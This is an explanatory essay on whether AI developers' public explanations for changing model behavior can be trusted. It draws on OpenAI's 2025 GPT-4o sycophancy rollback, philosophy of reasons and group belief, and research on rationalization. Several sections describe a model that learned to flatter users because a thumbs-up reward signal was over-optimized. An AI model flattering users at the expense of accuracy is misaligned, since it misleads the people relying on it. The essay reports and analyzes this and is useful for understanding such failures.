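# Can Outsiders Trust AI Developers' Stated Reasons for Changing Model Behavior?

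## What do developers publish when they change a model's behavior, and why might it be doubted?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that same week and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

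Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep changing the models after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, at a time when it counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. Developers often explain such changes publicly, and outsiders have little other information about them because companies keep the training data, most test results and pre-launch discussions private. How an explanation reads can also affect the company's finances, lawsuits and standing with governments.

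### How a deployed model changes

A model gets its general abilities from initial training on a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers and behaves. As OpenAI described its own procedure, the model first learns from examples of good answers written by people or other models. Then it writes answers to prompts, the training system gives each answer a set of scores, called reward signals, and the system adjusts the model so that highly scored kinds of answer become more likely. One signal may track whether the answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. If the developer adds a signal or changes its weight, the model's behavior shifts, sometimes in ways nobody planned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a surge of goblin metaphors in the company's models to a signal meant to reward a "Nerdy" personality, which had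 been giving high scores to creature words.

Users can see the goblins, but not the signal, its weight or the data. Some users get a new version before OpenAI announces it, because the company runs A/B tests in which it gives a small group the candidate model and compares ratings and usage patterns.

A quicker method is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its Claude apps, so anyone can compare them line by line. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found new rules on song lyrics, cartoon characters, illegal drugs and the length of answers. Users can learn far more from these prompts than they can about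 post-training, but the published record is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats run on unpublished versions. Willison found that the rule on ending abusive conversations was gone from the published prompt, but when he asked the model, it could still describe one and attributed it to unpublished blocks of instructions. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it does not publish every version.

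Developers can also change a model's behavior by lowering a setting, without changing the model or its prompt. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spends on a question at the standard and light levels. It also reduced the time at the "Extended" level by accident and restored it on February 4, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Accidental and deliberate reductions look the same to users, because in both cases answers arrive sooner and may be worse.

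Added safeguards are easier to notice. Many are classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a classifier that detects risky biology requests and passes them to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. Users see that fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, programmers who reach the models through the API, the channel by which other software calls a model, get a refusal marker and the name of the policy area. The trigger can be harder to identify because, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states, the checks on Opus 5 also cover files, search results and stored memory that the user never typed.

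Finally, a developer can replace or retire a model. OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, with no change to the API. With such notice, users know the date and the names of the old and new models, but they can't see how the replacement differs. They also may not have chosen it. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models.

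### Where the reasons appear

Developers give their fullest explanations in postmortems, which are published accounts of what went wrong, why, and what will change. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* in response to complaints that its programming tool had got worse.

Release notes give much less detail. The October 16, 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* lists faster responses and better use of tools for GPT-6 Pro but gives no reason. When release notes do give a reason, it can be as short as half a sentence. OpenAI explained the cut in thinking time by writing that "we observed users prefer faster responses", and gave no figures.

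OpenAI also revises its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The August 18, 2026 revision clarified how models should relate to teenagers and how they should handle false premises in a question. A revision is evidence of OpenAI's intentions and only indirect evidence of how any model behaves. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company usually writes the document to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind the text.

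Developers also explain new versions of their policies. When Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that governs its safeguards against catastrophic risks, it published a long account of why the old version no longer worked. Executives comment on changes too, usually briefly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant: "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better."

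### Three claims in one explanation

A published rationale can contain claims about what caused the behavior and why the company made its decision, and a promise about what it will do in future. Anthropic's postmortem on Claude Code contains all three, and checking each one requires a different kind of evidence.

Experiments and logs can support a developer's claims about causes. Anthropic blamed three changes. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Anthropic tested the prompt by removing lines to measure the effect of each, and on one evaluation it found a 3% drop for two models. The data from OpenAI's goblin inquiry are richer. The Nerdy personality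 accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the suspect reward signal favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. This is decent evidence of a cause, although nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the audit. The effect of the effort setting is easier to check, since Claude Code lets users change it and compare the results.

Anthropic's stated reason for the decision is harder to verify. According to Anthropic, it chose medium effort because high effort sometimes made the model think so long that the program seemed frozen, and because medium did only slightly worse in internal tests while running much faster. Outsiders could confirm the claims about speed and quality and still not know why the company made the switch. Medium effort would have had the same effect on the code whether Anthropic wanted to shorten users' waits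 or reduce its own computing. Outsiders would need evidence of the motive, such as messages, meeting notes, cost forecasts or rejected options recorded at the time, or testimony from the people who decided.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less intelligent. Only its later conduct can show whether it kept this promise. The firmness of the wording also matters. In its revised scaling policy, Anthropic called its new safety targets "nonbinding but publicly-declared", which gives outsiders much less to hold it to than a commitment would.

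A company that explains a caching bug in detail shows that it understands its software, but not why it approved the change that contained the bug. Readers can be tempted to trust the rest of a postmortem because the technical part is convincing.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Suppose a company shortens its chatbot's answers and writes in the release notes that users prefer short ones, but the head of product approved the change to reduce the computing bill. User preference is the stated reason, the one the developer gives publicly for the change, while reducing the bill is the operative reason, the one that actually led the developer to make it.

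If the employee who wrote the note had seen only a user survey and believed it had settled the matter, her stated reason is sincere but false, since the change was made for another reason. If she knew about the bill and cited the survey to hide it, her stated reason is a pretext. Users may well prefer short answers in either case, so checking the survey would not reveal which one is true.

### What a developer might gain

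Usage and revenue are the most obvious incentives. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's tone warmer in November 2025, Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had grown strongly attached to the chatbot's personality and had openly rebelled when it changed. A developer that wants to keep its subscribers has good reason to care about such reactions. OpenAI has also stated in the Model Spec that it intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue, so it would find a revenue motive awkward to admit.

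Competition can determine what a company releases and when. 9to5Mac described GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as a "code red" response to Google's Gemini. A developer in that position might sincerely describe the new model's improvements but leave out the reason for its timing.

Computing cost is harder to spot as a motive because saving money so often coincides with making a model faster. Shorter reasoning reduces the user's wait and the company's computing bill. OpenAI's cut in thinking time and Anthropic's lower default effort both fit that description, and both companies explained the changes in terms of what users wanted. Anthropic went back to the more expensive default on April 7, about five weeks after the change, when users complained. That counts somewhat against a pure cost motive, but only somewhat, because angry customers can also cost a company money.

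Governments also create incentives. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and officials can also apply pressure informally. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the US administration asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and that Altman spoke of "many changes" after talks with officials. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier, trained while "working closely with the government", to block the technique in over 99% of cases. Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the behavior in question as routine defensive security work, so a reader may wonder whether caution or the government did more to prompt the change. Developers sometimes state political incentives openly. Anthropic listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons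 for rewriting its scaling policy, and one of the goals in OpenAI's Model Spec is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate".

None of these incentives proves that a stated reason is insincere. A company with hundreds of millions of users has a commercial stake in almost any change it makes, whether or not its stated reason is honest. Its interests also have much in common with its users' interests. For example, people dislike waiting for an answer. An incentive is a reason to look for further evidence, which may support or undermine the stated reason.

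The new rule on song lyrics in Claude's system prompt shows the limits of inferring a developer's motive from an incentive and a date. Publishers belonging to Sony and Warner sued Anthropic on August 28, 2026 over its alleged use of tens of thousands of compositions in training, as reported in Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). Within days, the published prompt for Fable 5.1 forbade the model to reproduce lyrics even in part, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. He may well be right, but Anthropic had long been under legal pressure over copyright. It had agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers a year earlier, and the music company BMG had also sued it over 493 compositions. The new prompt also restricts drawings of cartoon characters, which have nothing to do with music publishing, and the launch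 of a new model is a natural time to rewrite a prompt. A draft of the lyrics rule from before August 28 would show that the filing did not prompt it, but only Anthropic could produce one.

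## What is a company's real reason, and can the company be wrong about it?

Even if Anthropic published every draft of its rule on song lyrics, outsiders might still disagree about why the company adopted it. A lawyer might have wanted the rule because of the lawsuits, while an engineer wanted it because earlier models had handled copyright inconsistently. Either might also misremember their reason. Before comparing a company's stated reason with its real one, outsiders therefore need some idea of what counts as a company's real reason and how the company could sincerely get it wrong.

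### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Philosophers separate normative reasons, which count in favor of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to adopt it. But the government may have adopted it partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, which would not change how much children benefit.

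A developer's test results can also show that a change was good without showing why the company made it, as Anthropic's did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked what makes one of a person's reasons the reason they acted. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains his point, we have many reasons for acting as we do, but only one is the reason we acted. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson answered that a reason explains an act by causing it. The cause has two parts: a favorable attitude toward acts of some kind, such as a desire to save money, and a belief that this act is of that kind. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons couldn't be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for making the causal view dominant. It still has critics. *Reasons for Action*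 (2011), for instance, argues that Davidson's answer has confused people about the place of the agent's own reasons, and offers a different account.

The causal view is useful because it makes the operative reason a matter of fact that evidence can support or undermine. If a desire to save money caused the decision, the company would usually have decided differently without that desire. This is the idea behind the but-for test, which is used to judge whether the decision would have been the same without a given reason.

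The but-for test can mislead even when only one person decides. An executive might approve shorter answers because a survey found that users like them, when she would otherwise have approved them to save on computing costs. The survey fails the test because the outcome would have been the same without it, yet it was the reason she acted on. A stated reason that fails the test isn't necessarily a pretext, because the person may have had a second reason that would have led to the same decision.

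People also act from mixed motives, meaning several reasons that all contribute to one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who vacuums early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. If asked, that person would probably mention the lack of time. The answer would be true but would omit the reason the neighbor would most like to know. Companies with mixed motives can also give true but incomplete answers.

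The encyclopedia also separates both kinds of reason from explanatory reasons, which help explain an act although the person didn't act on them. Othello's jealousy helps explain why he kills Desdemona, but the reason he acts on is her supposed infidelity. Something similar can happen in a company that pays its product team a bonus for increasing usage. The team runs experiments that mostly measure usage, and the executives see the results and approve a more flattering model because "users prefer it". Nobody in the meeting is thinking about the bonus, but it helps explain the decision because it determined what evidence the executives saw. An outsider who later discovered the bonus would learn something important about the decision without having caught anyone lying.

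### Whose reasons count as the company's

Most changes to a model involve many people. Engineers may want a new reward signal because it fixes a fault, product managers because it should keep subscribers, and executives because a competitor has just released something better. In such a case, "the company's reason" may not refer to anything.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this objection about legislatures in a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. When a bill passes, a majority has voted for it, but the members' reasons "may well be as varied as their number" (quoted in Doerfler 2017, *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*). According to *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning 2015), legal schools of thought that otherwise disagree about how to read statutes agree that a body like Congress has no subjective intention about the difficult questions that reach courts.

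Another of Shepsle's arguments concerns what the members want rather than why they want it. Suppose three executives must choose between a warm, a neutral and a blunt version of a chatbot. The first ranks them warm, neutral, blunt. The second ranks them neutral, blunt, warm, and the third ranks them blunt, warm, neutral. Two of the three prefer warm to neutral, two prefer neutral to blunt, and two prefer blunt to warm. If they vote on two versions and then put the winner against the remaining one, the remaining one always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the version, and it would be wrong to explain the result by saying that the executives preferred it.

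Doerfler accepts that Congress has almost no shared intentions, but he thinks Shepsle gives the wrong explanation. In his view, a group can intend something without adding up its members' attitudes, because members can delegate. If a company's general counsel intends to settle a lawsuit, the company intends to settle it, even if most employees have never heard of the suit. This works because people in the company share an intention to leave legal strategy to the general counsel. Members of Congress have no such agreement to treat a bill's sponsors as speaking for everyone.

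This makes Shepsle's objection weaker for companies than for legislatures. There are also acts that only a group can perform. Stoutland (2008) points out that no individual can declare a stock dividend, and that the corporation does so intentionally. Releasing a model to ChatGPT's users is plausibly the same sort of act. If the company authorized its head of product to approve the release, her reason is the best candidate for the company's reason.

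But sometimes the person with authority only approves what others have worked out. If the head of product approves an update because every team recommended it, her reason is their agreement, and an outsider has to find out why the teams recommended it. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* gives sensible advice on how to do this. It rejects what it calls "cheap intent skepticism" on the ground that groups do make decisions, and it recommends studying evidence of the context in which they made them instead of imagining a collective mind. For a company, that evidence would include the proposal, the alternatives people considered and the rules for approving one of them.

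### Can a group believe something that its members don't?

In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth asks whether talk of a group's purposes is just a summary of its members' attitudes. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that it can't always be. On their account, a group is an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals, and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. To do this, a group needs organization, but it doesn't need a brain or consciousness of its own. Their main argument starts from a puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

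Suppose three executives must decide whether to withdraw an update. Under the company's policy, they should withdraw it if it has made the model more flattering and if the flattery is harming users. Anna believes both. Ben believes the model is more flattering but not that the flattery harms anyone. Carla believes that flattery is harming users but that the update didn't increase it.

| | More flattering? | Flattery harming users? | Withdraw? |
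|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company takes the majority view on all three questions, it contradicts itself by accepting both conditions for withdrawing the update but refusing to withdraw it. List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives each member equal weight, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. A group that wants to be consistent must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. For example, the executives could vote only on the two conditions and let the policy determine whether to withdraw the update.

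The company would then withdraw the update and could publish both conditions as its reasons. This would accurately report how it reached the decision, even though two of its three executives opposed withdrawal. If Ben later told a journalist that he had never believed the update was harming anyone, his statement would be true but would not show that the published reason was a pretext.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey worries that accounts of group belief based on what a group officially accepts count some lies as honest statements. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), she discusses a tobacco company whose directors know that smoking is dangerous but jointly adopt the position that it isn't. If the company believes whatever its directors formally adopt, it believes its own denials and isn't lying. Lackey thinks this is plainly wrong. On her account, a group believes something only if a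 significant proportion of its operative members (those with relevant decision-making authority) believe it and their grounds fit together. She says a group lies when it states something it believes is false, intending to deceive its audience about it.

A company can therefore lie through a sincere employee. For example, executives might hide a cost motive from the writer of the release notes by showing her only a favorable user survey. If she then cites the survey as the reason for the change, the company is lying even though she isn't.

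List and Pettit could reply that announcing a position isn't enough to make it a group's belief, because the position also has to guide what the group does. A tobacco company that planned its legal defense around the dangers of smoking would not be acting on its official denial. This reply is fair and narrows the gap between the two accounts. Still, Lackey's account is better for judging whether a published rationale is sincere, since a company shouldn't be able to make a statement honest by adopting a resolution. List and Pettit's account is more helpful for explaining why a company decided as it did when its procedure produces a group position that differs from its members' opinions.

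The legal scholar Bell argues that a legislature's official explanations of a statute deserve legal recognition because the legislature proclaimed them publicly, whatever its members privately wanted. That may be a good reason to hold an institution to its words, but it doesn't help establish why the institution acted.

### Five people approve a less flattering model

Suppose five people vote unanimously to release a model that flatters users less. Two want to protect users, two want to limit the risk of lawsuits, and one wants to save money through the new model's shorter answers. For simplicity, assume each person has only that one reason and would have voted no without it.

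To apply the but-for test, we remove one reason at a time and recount the votes. Removing the concern for users takes away two votes and leaves three. Removing the legal risk also leaves three, and removing the saving leaves four. Whether the company would still release the model depends on how many votes it requires.

| Votes needed | Without user welfare | Without legal risk | Without cost saving | Reasons that pass the but-for test |
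|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Released | Released | Released | None |
| Four of five | Not released | Not released | Released | User welfare, legal risk |
| All five | Not released | Not released | Not released | All three |

Under majority rule, removing any one reason would not have stopped the release, but removing any two would have, so the reasons together still explain the company's decision. Under unanimity, each reason was necessary, including the one that moved only one person. The five people and their motives are the same in both cases, and only the voting rule differs, which outsiders usually don't know.

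A reason passes the test only if it moved more voters than there were votes to spare. Five yes votes under majority rule leave two to spare, so a reason must have moved at least three voters. If three of the five had voted for the sake of users, user welfare would have been the only reason to pass, and could fairly be called the operative reason. A vote of three to two leaves no votes to spare, so every reason that moved someone on the winning side passes.

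The number of people behind a reason is also a poor guide to how much the reason mattered. Under majority rule, neither the two who care about users nor the two who fear lawsuits can win the vote alone, but any two of the three camps can win together. The one person who wants to save money therefore has as much influence over the result as either pair. If the company described cost as a minor consideration because only one person raised it, that would accurately describe the discussion but understate cost's influence on the vote.

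Suppose the company announces that it released the model "to protect users from flattery". The announcement has some basis, because two of the five acted on that reason. But it wrongly suggests that there was a single operative reason. The test identifies none under majority rule, two if the company requires four votes, and three under unanimity. "Protecting users was one of our reasons" would have been accurate under every rule. If all five knew about the legal motive and agreed to leave it out of the announcement, they used a partly true reason as a pretext. If each assumed that the others shared their own concern, the announcement could be sincere but still misleading.

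Real decisions are messier, because people often have more than one reason and influence one another before they vote. Someone whose argument for the new model fails might find another. At many companies there is no vote, and one executive decides after hearing from several teams. The outsider should then ask why the executive chose the release, and how many other people held each reason matters only as far as she relied on that count. Some teams may also have a veto. The legal team's consent may have been necessary for the release even if legal risk was nobody's reason for proposing it.

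### Sincere mistakes about one's own reasons

The people in the examples so far knew why they acted. A large body of psychological research suggests that people often don't know their reasons but give an explanation anyway. They construct these explanations, called post-hoc rationalizations, after a decision and present them as what led to it. People who rationalize often believe what they say.

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked them why, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them.

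In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and then, given a category, named the first example that came to mind. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students rarely mentioned the words they had just memorized. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

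Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in these situations infer a plausible cause for their choice from general ideas about why people do things, rather than observing what caused it. In several of the experiments, people who had only heard the situation described guessed much the same reasons that the participants gave. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an explanation that any outsider could have guessed is weak evidence of what caused a choice, even when it comes from the person who made it.

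The stocking study has drawn much criticism. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggest that shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and kept the most recent one when they saw no difference. Position would then have affected the choice only through the shoppers' judgment of quality, so when they cited quality, they would have been giving a real but incomplete reason.

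Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided part of this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made, so that the explanations could not be right. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

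Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting everyone who claimed afterward to have suspected something. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some pointed to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. So a confident and detailed explanation may be no more accurate than a vague one.

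Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), and participants again missed most of the switches. But for some choices, an interviewer first guided them through a careful description of how they had chosen, and they noticed 80% of those switches. People seem to have better access to their decisions than the original results suggested, as long as someone questions them soon enough and in enough detail.

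*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* by Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley (2004) reports the experiment that most resembles a business decision. Students chose between two strong candidates for a management job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the students didn't know the candidates' sex, 76% chose the one with more education. When that candidate was a man, 75% did, but when she was a woman, only 43% did, and the students became less likely to call education the most important qualification. They explained their choices by the candidates' qualifications, and either qualification would have been a respectable reason. The researchers could detect the bias only by comparing groups who saw the same qualifications with the sexes reversed.

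A company choosing between two versions of a model could do much the same thing without noticing. Suppose one version scores better on accuracy and the other keeps users in the app longer. A team that already wants to release the second version may decide that usage is the better measure of what people want. Its explanation would cite real data and a defensible standard, and the team might well believe it, even though its preference for the second version determined which standard it used.

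### Can rationalization be useful?

In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that rationalizations can be useful even though they are fictions, because they attribute actions to reasoning that didn't produce them. Habits, instincts and social norms also guide what people do, and they often contain good information that nobody has put into words. A person can extract some of this information by asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then use it in later decisions.

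Suppose engineers have always released updates to a small group of users first because that was the custom when they joined. When someone asks why, one of them says that a gradual release catches faults before they reach everyone. That wasn't their reason, but it is true, and it improves their later conduct because they can now apply it to cases the custom never covered, such as changes to a system prompt.

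Whether a rationalization is useful depends on whether the original behavior had something sensible behind it. If a team made its chatbot warmer because of pressure to increase usage, and afterward explained that people benefit from warmth, it may build that belief into the next model. The rationalization would then spread an error. Cushman's argument is also about a reason's later usefulness, and a reason can guide future decisions well even if it is a false account of the past. That usefulness doesn't help an outsider learn why the company acted, although a reason that employees have come to believe may affect what the company does next.

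### From individuals to companies

These experiments don't apply directly to companies. The participants chose alone, within seconds or minutes, and had little at stake. An executive who approves a new model has usually heard people argue about it for weeks, and colleagues who were in the room can contradict her later. Something as trivial as the position of an item in a row is unlikely to explain such a decision, although the way a team presents the options might matter a great deal.

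An employee can explain the company's reasons sincerely, confidently and in detail, and still be wrong. This matters as much when former employees give evidence as when companies publish postmortems. Someone who left after a dispute may also have reconstructed the decision afterward, in a way that makes the company look worse.

Companies can also be wrong about their own reasons in ways that individuals can't. The person who writes a postmortem may not have taken part in the decision, and some of those who did may have left. An engineer remembers the test results, a lawyer remembers the legal advice, and a writer combines their accounts into one story. Each account may be accurate while the story connects them wrongly, for example by presenting a test as the basis for a decision that executives had made the day before the test. Lawyers and communications staff may then remove whatever sounds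 damaging. The resulting explanation can be false even if nobody involved said anything they believed to be untrue.

Companies, however, keep written records. The participants in the photograph experiment had no record to check their memory against, and a note with the number of the chosen face would have exposed the trick immediately. Proposals, test reports and messages from before a decision can likewise expose a mistaken account of a company's reasons, because nobody can change them later to fit the outcome without leaving a discrepancy. Under a related rule, American courts generally refuse to uphold a government agency's decision for reasons the agency gives only afterward.

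Records have weaknesses too. Employees who expect a lawsuit choose their words carefully, and some of the most important conversations are never recorded. A memo can also be a rationalization if its writer had already settled on the answer, as Norton's students apparently had when they ranked the qualifications. So it matters more when the company set its standard than when it made the decision. If a document sets out how the company will judge an update before anyone has seen the test results, it is much harder to slant toward a preferred choice. If the company then releases the update based on a different measure, an outsider who has both that document and the record of the decision can see that the standard changed, even if everyone at the company sincerely believes it didn't.

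## Did OpenAI's account of the 2025 sycophancy update match what happened inside?

OpenAI hasn't published its internal records of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but some of its employees later described the release to reporters. Their accounts agree with most of what OpenAI wrote about the fault in training. They also include facts OpenAI left out about the decision to release the model.

### From release to postmortem

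OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI spent the weekend watching feedback and usage, and by Sunday had concluded the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Free users got it first, and on April 29 Altman posted that paid users would follow (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*).

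In its short post of April 29, OpenAI said it had wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI didn't mention that any tester had raised doubts, or explain how it had decided to release the update. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

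Employees gave their own explanations. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback, according to VentureBeat. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes her explanation that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance". It also quotes her colleague Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed the system prompt, a "system message that had unintended behavior effects".

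On May 2 OpenAI published the long postmortem. It described how the company trains and tests its models, gave a more detailed diagnosis, and admitted that releasing the update had been "the wrong call". Willison, who had criticized the first post, was delighted with the second.

### How a thumbs-up can produce flattery

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company didn't specify what the primary signal measured.

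A signal can lose influence without changing. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.80 and a flattering one at 0.60, while the thumbs signal, which tracks what users click, scores them at 0.50 and 0.90. Training multiplies the thumbs score by a weight, adds it to the primary score, and favors the answer with the higher total. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

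| Weight on the thumbs score | Total for the candid answer | Total for the flattering answer | Favored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Candid |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | Flattering |

The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.20 higher in every row. The thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.40 higher, so the flattering answer gets the higher total once the thumbs signal's weight exceeds 0.5.

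In the same example, engineers could miss the problem by testing each change separately. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher than the flattering one. Suppose another change adds 0.10 to the flattering answer's score. On its own, that change would raise the score to only 0.70, below the candid answer's 0.80. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.97 and the candid answer 0.95.

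In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' clicks on the thumbs buttons. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers, but a thumbs-up rates only one. Lambert thinks this reward model was probably too easy to over-optimize against, meaning that the chatbot learned to write whatever raised the predicted score, even where a high score no longer meant a good answer. He also cites the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, as ChatGPT users do when they rate its answers.

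The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI's two posts don't quite agree about the thumbs data. In the short post, OpenAI presented such feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the long one it said this update had added the thumbs signal. Willison was surprised that the signal was new, because OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks less directly, such as to choose training examples, but it didn't say whether it had.

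McLaughlin's explanation differs from OpenAI's postmortem, which mentioned the system prompt only as part of the repair. According to Lambert, the release changed both the model and its system prompt, so the prompt may have added to the flattery. McLaughlin may have been repeating an early theory that his colleagues later dropped, or OpenAI may have left out a contributing cause.

### What employees told the New York Times

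The New York Times published Hill and Valentino-DeVries's article in November 2025, almost seven months after the postmortem. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Employees called the version released in April HH and the one released in late March GG. OpenAI restored GG when it rolled back HH.

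| What OpenAI published | What Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| A signal from user feedback helped weaken the primary signal | Teams found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked | Confirmed as the teams' own conclusion |
| OpenAI released the update despite some testers' doubts | Model Behavior thought HH felt off, but the metrics prevailed | Confirmed |
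| No deployment test tracked sycophancy | Work on such tests had begun but was unfinished | Confirmed |
| Users who tried the model gave positive signals | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily | Confirmed, with the return rate left out |
| Hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior had a Slack channel about sycophancy | Contradicted, unless "flagged" has a narrow meaning |
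| The restored version was "more balanced" | GG was sycophantic too | True by comparison, with GG's fault left out |
| OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold one update | HH had first beaten several other versions in A/B tests | Left out |

OpenAI deserves credit for the second and third rows, because it volunteered both unflattering facts months before the Times article. It disclosed that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off and that it had released the model anyway. It also admitted that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while" without adding a test for it to the release process. If OpenAI had only wanted to protect itself, it could have truthfully said just that its tests had failed to detect the problem. Some experts who spoke to the Times were astonished that the release process had no test for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

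The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Employees who spoke with the company's approval had a reason to protect it, while anonymous ones may have had grievances. By November they all knew how badly the release had gone, and hindsight can make people remember a vague unease as a clear warning. For the disputed facts about April, the article relies on employees' recollections and quotes no documents from the time. But several people supported the most important of these claims, so they are less likely to be the result of one person's faulty memory.

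### The version OpenAI restored

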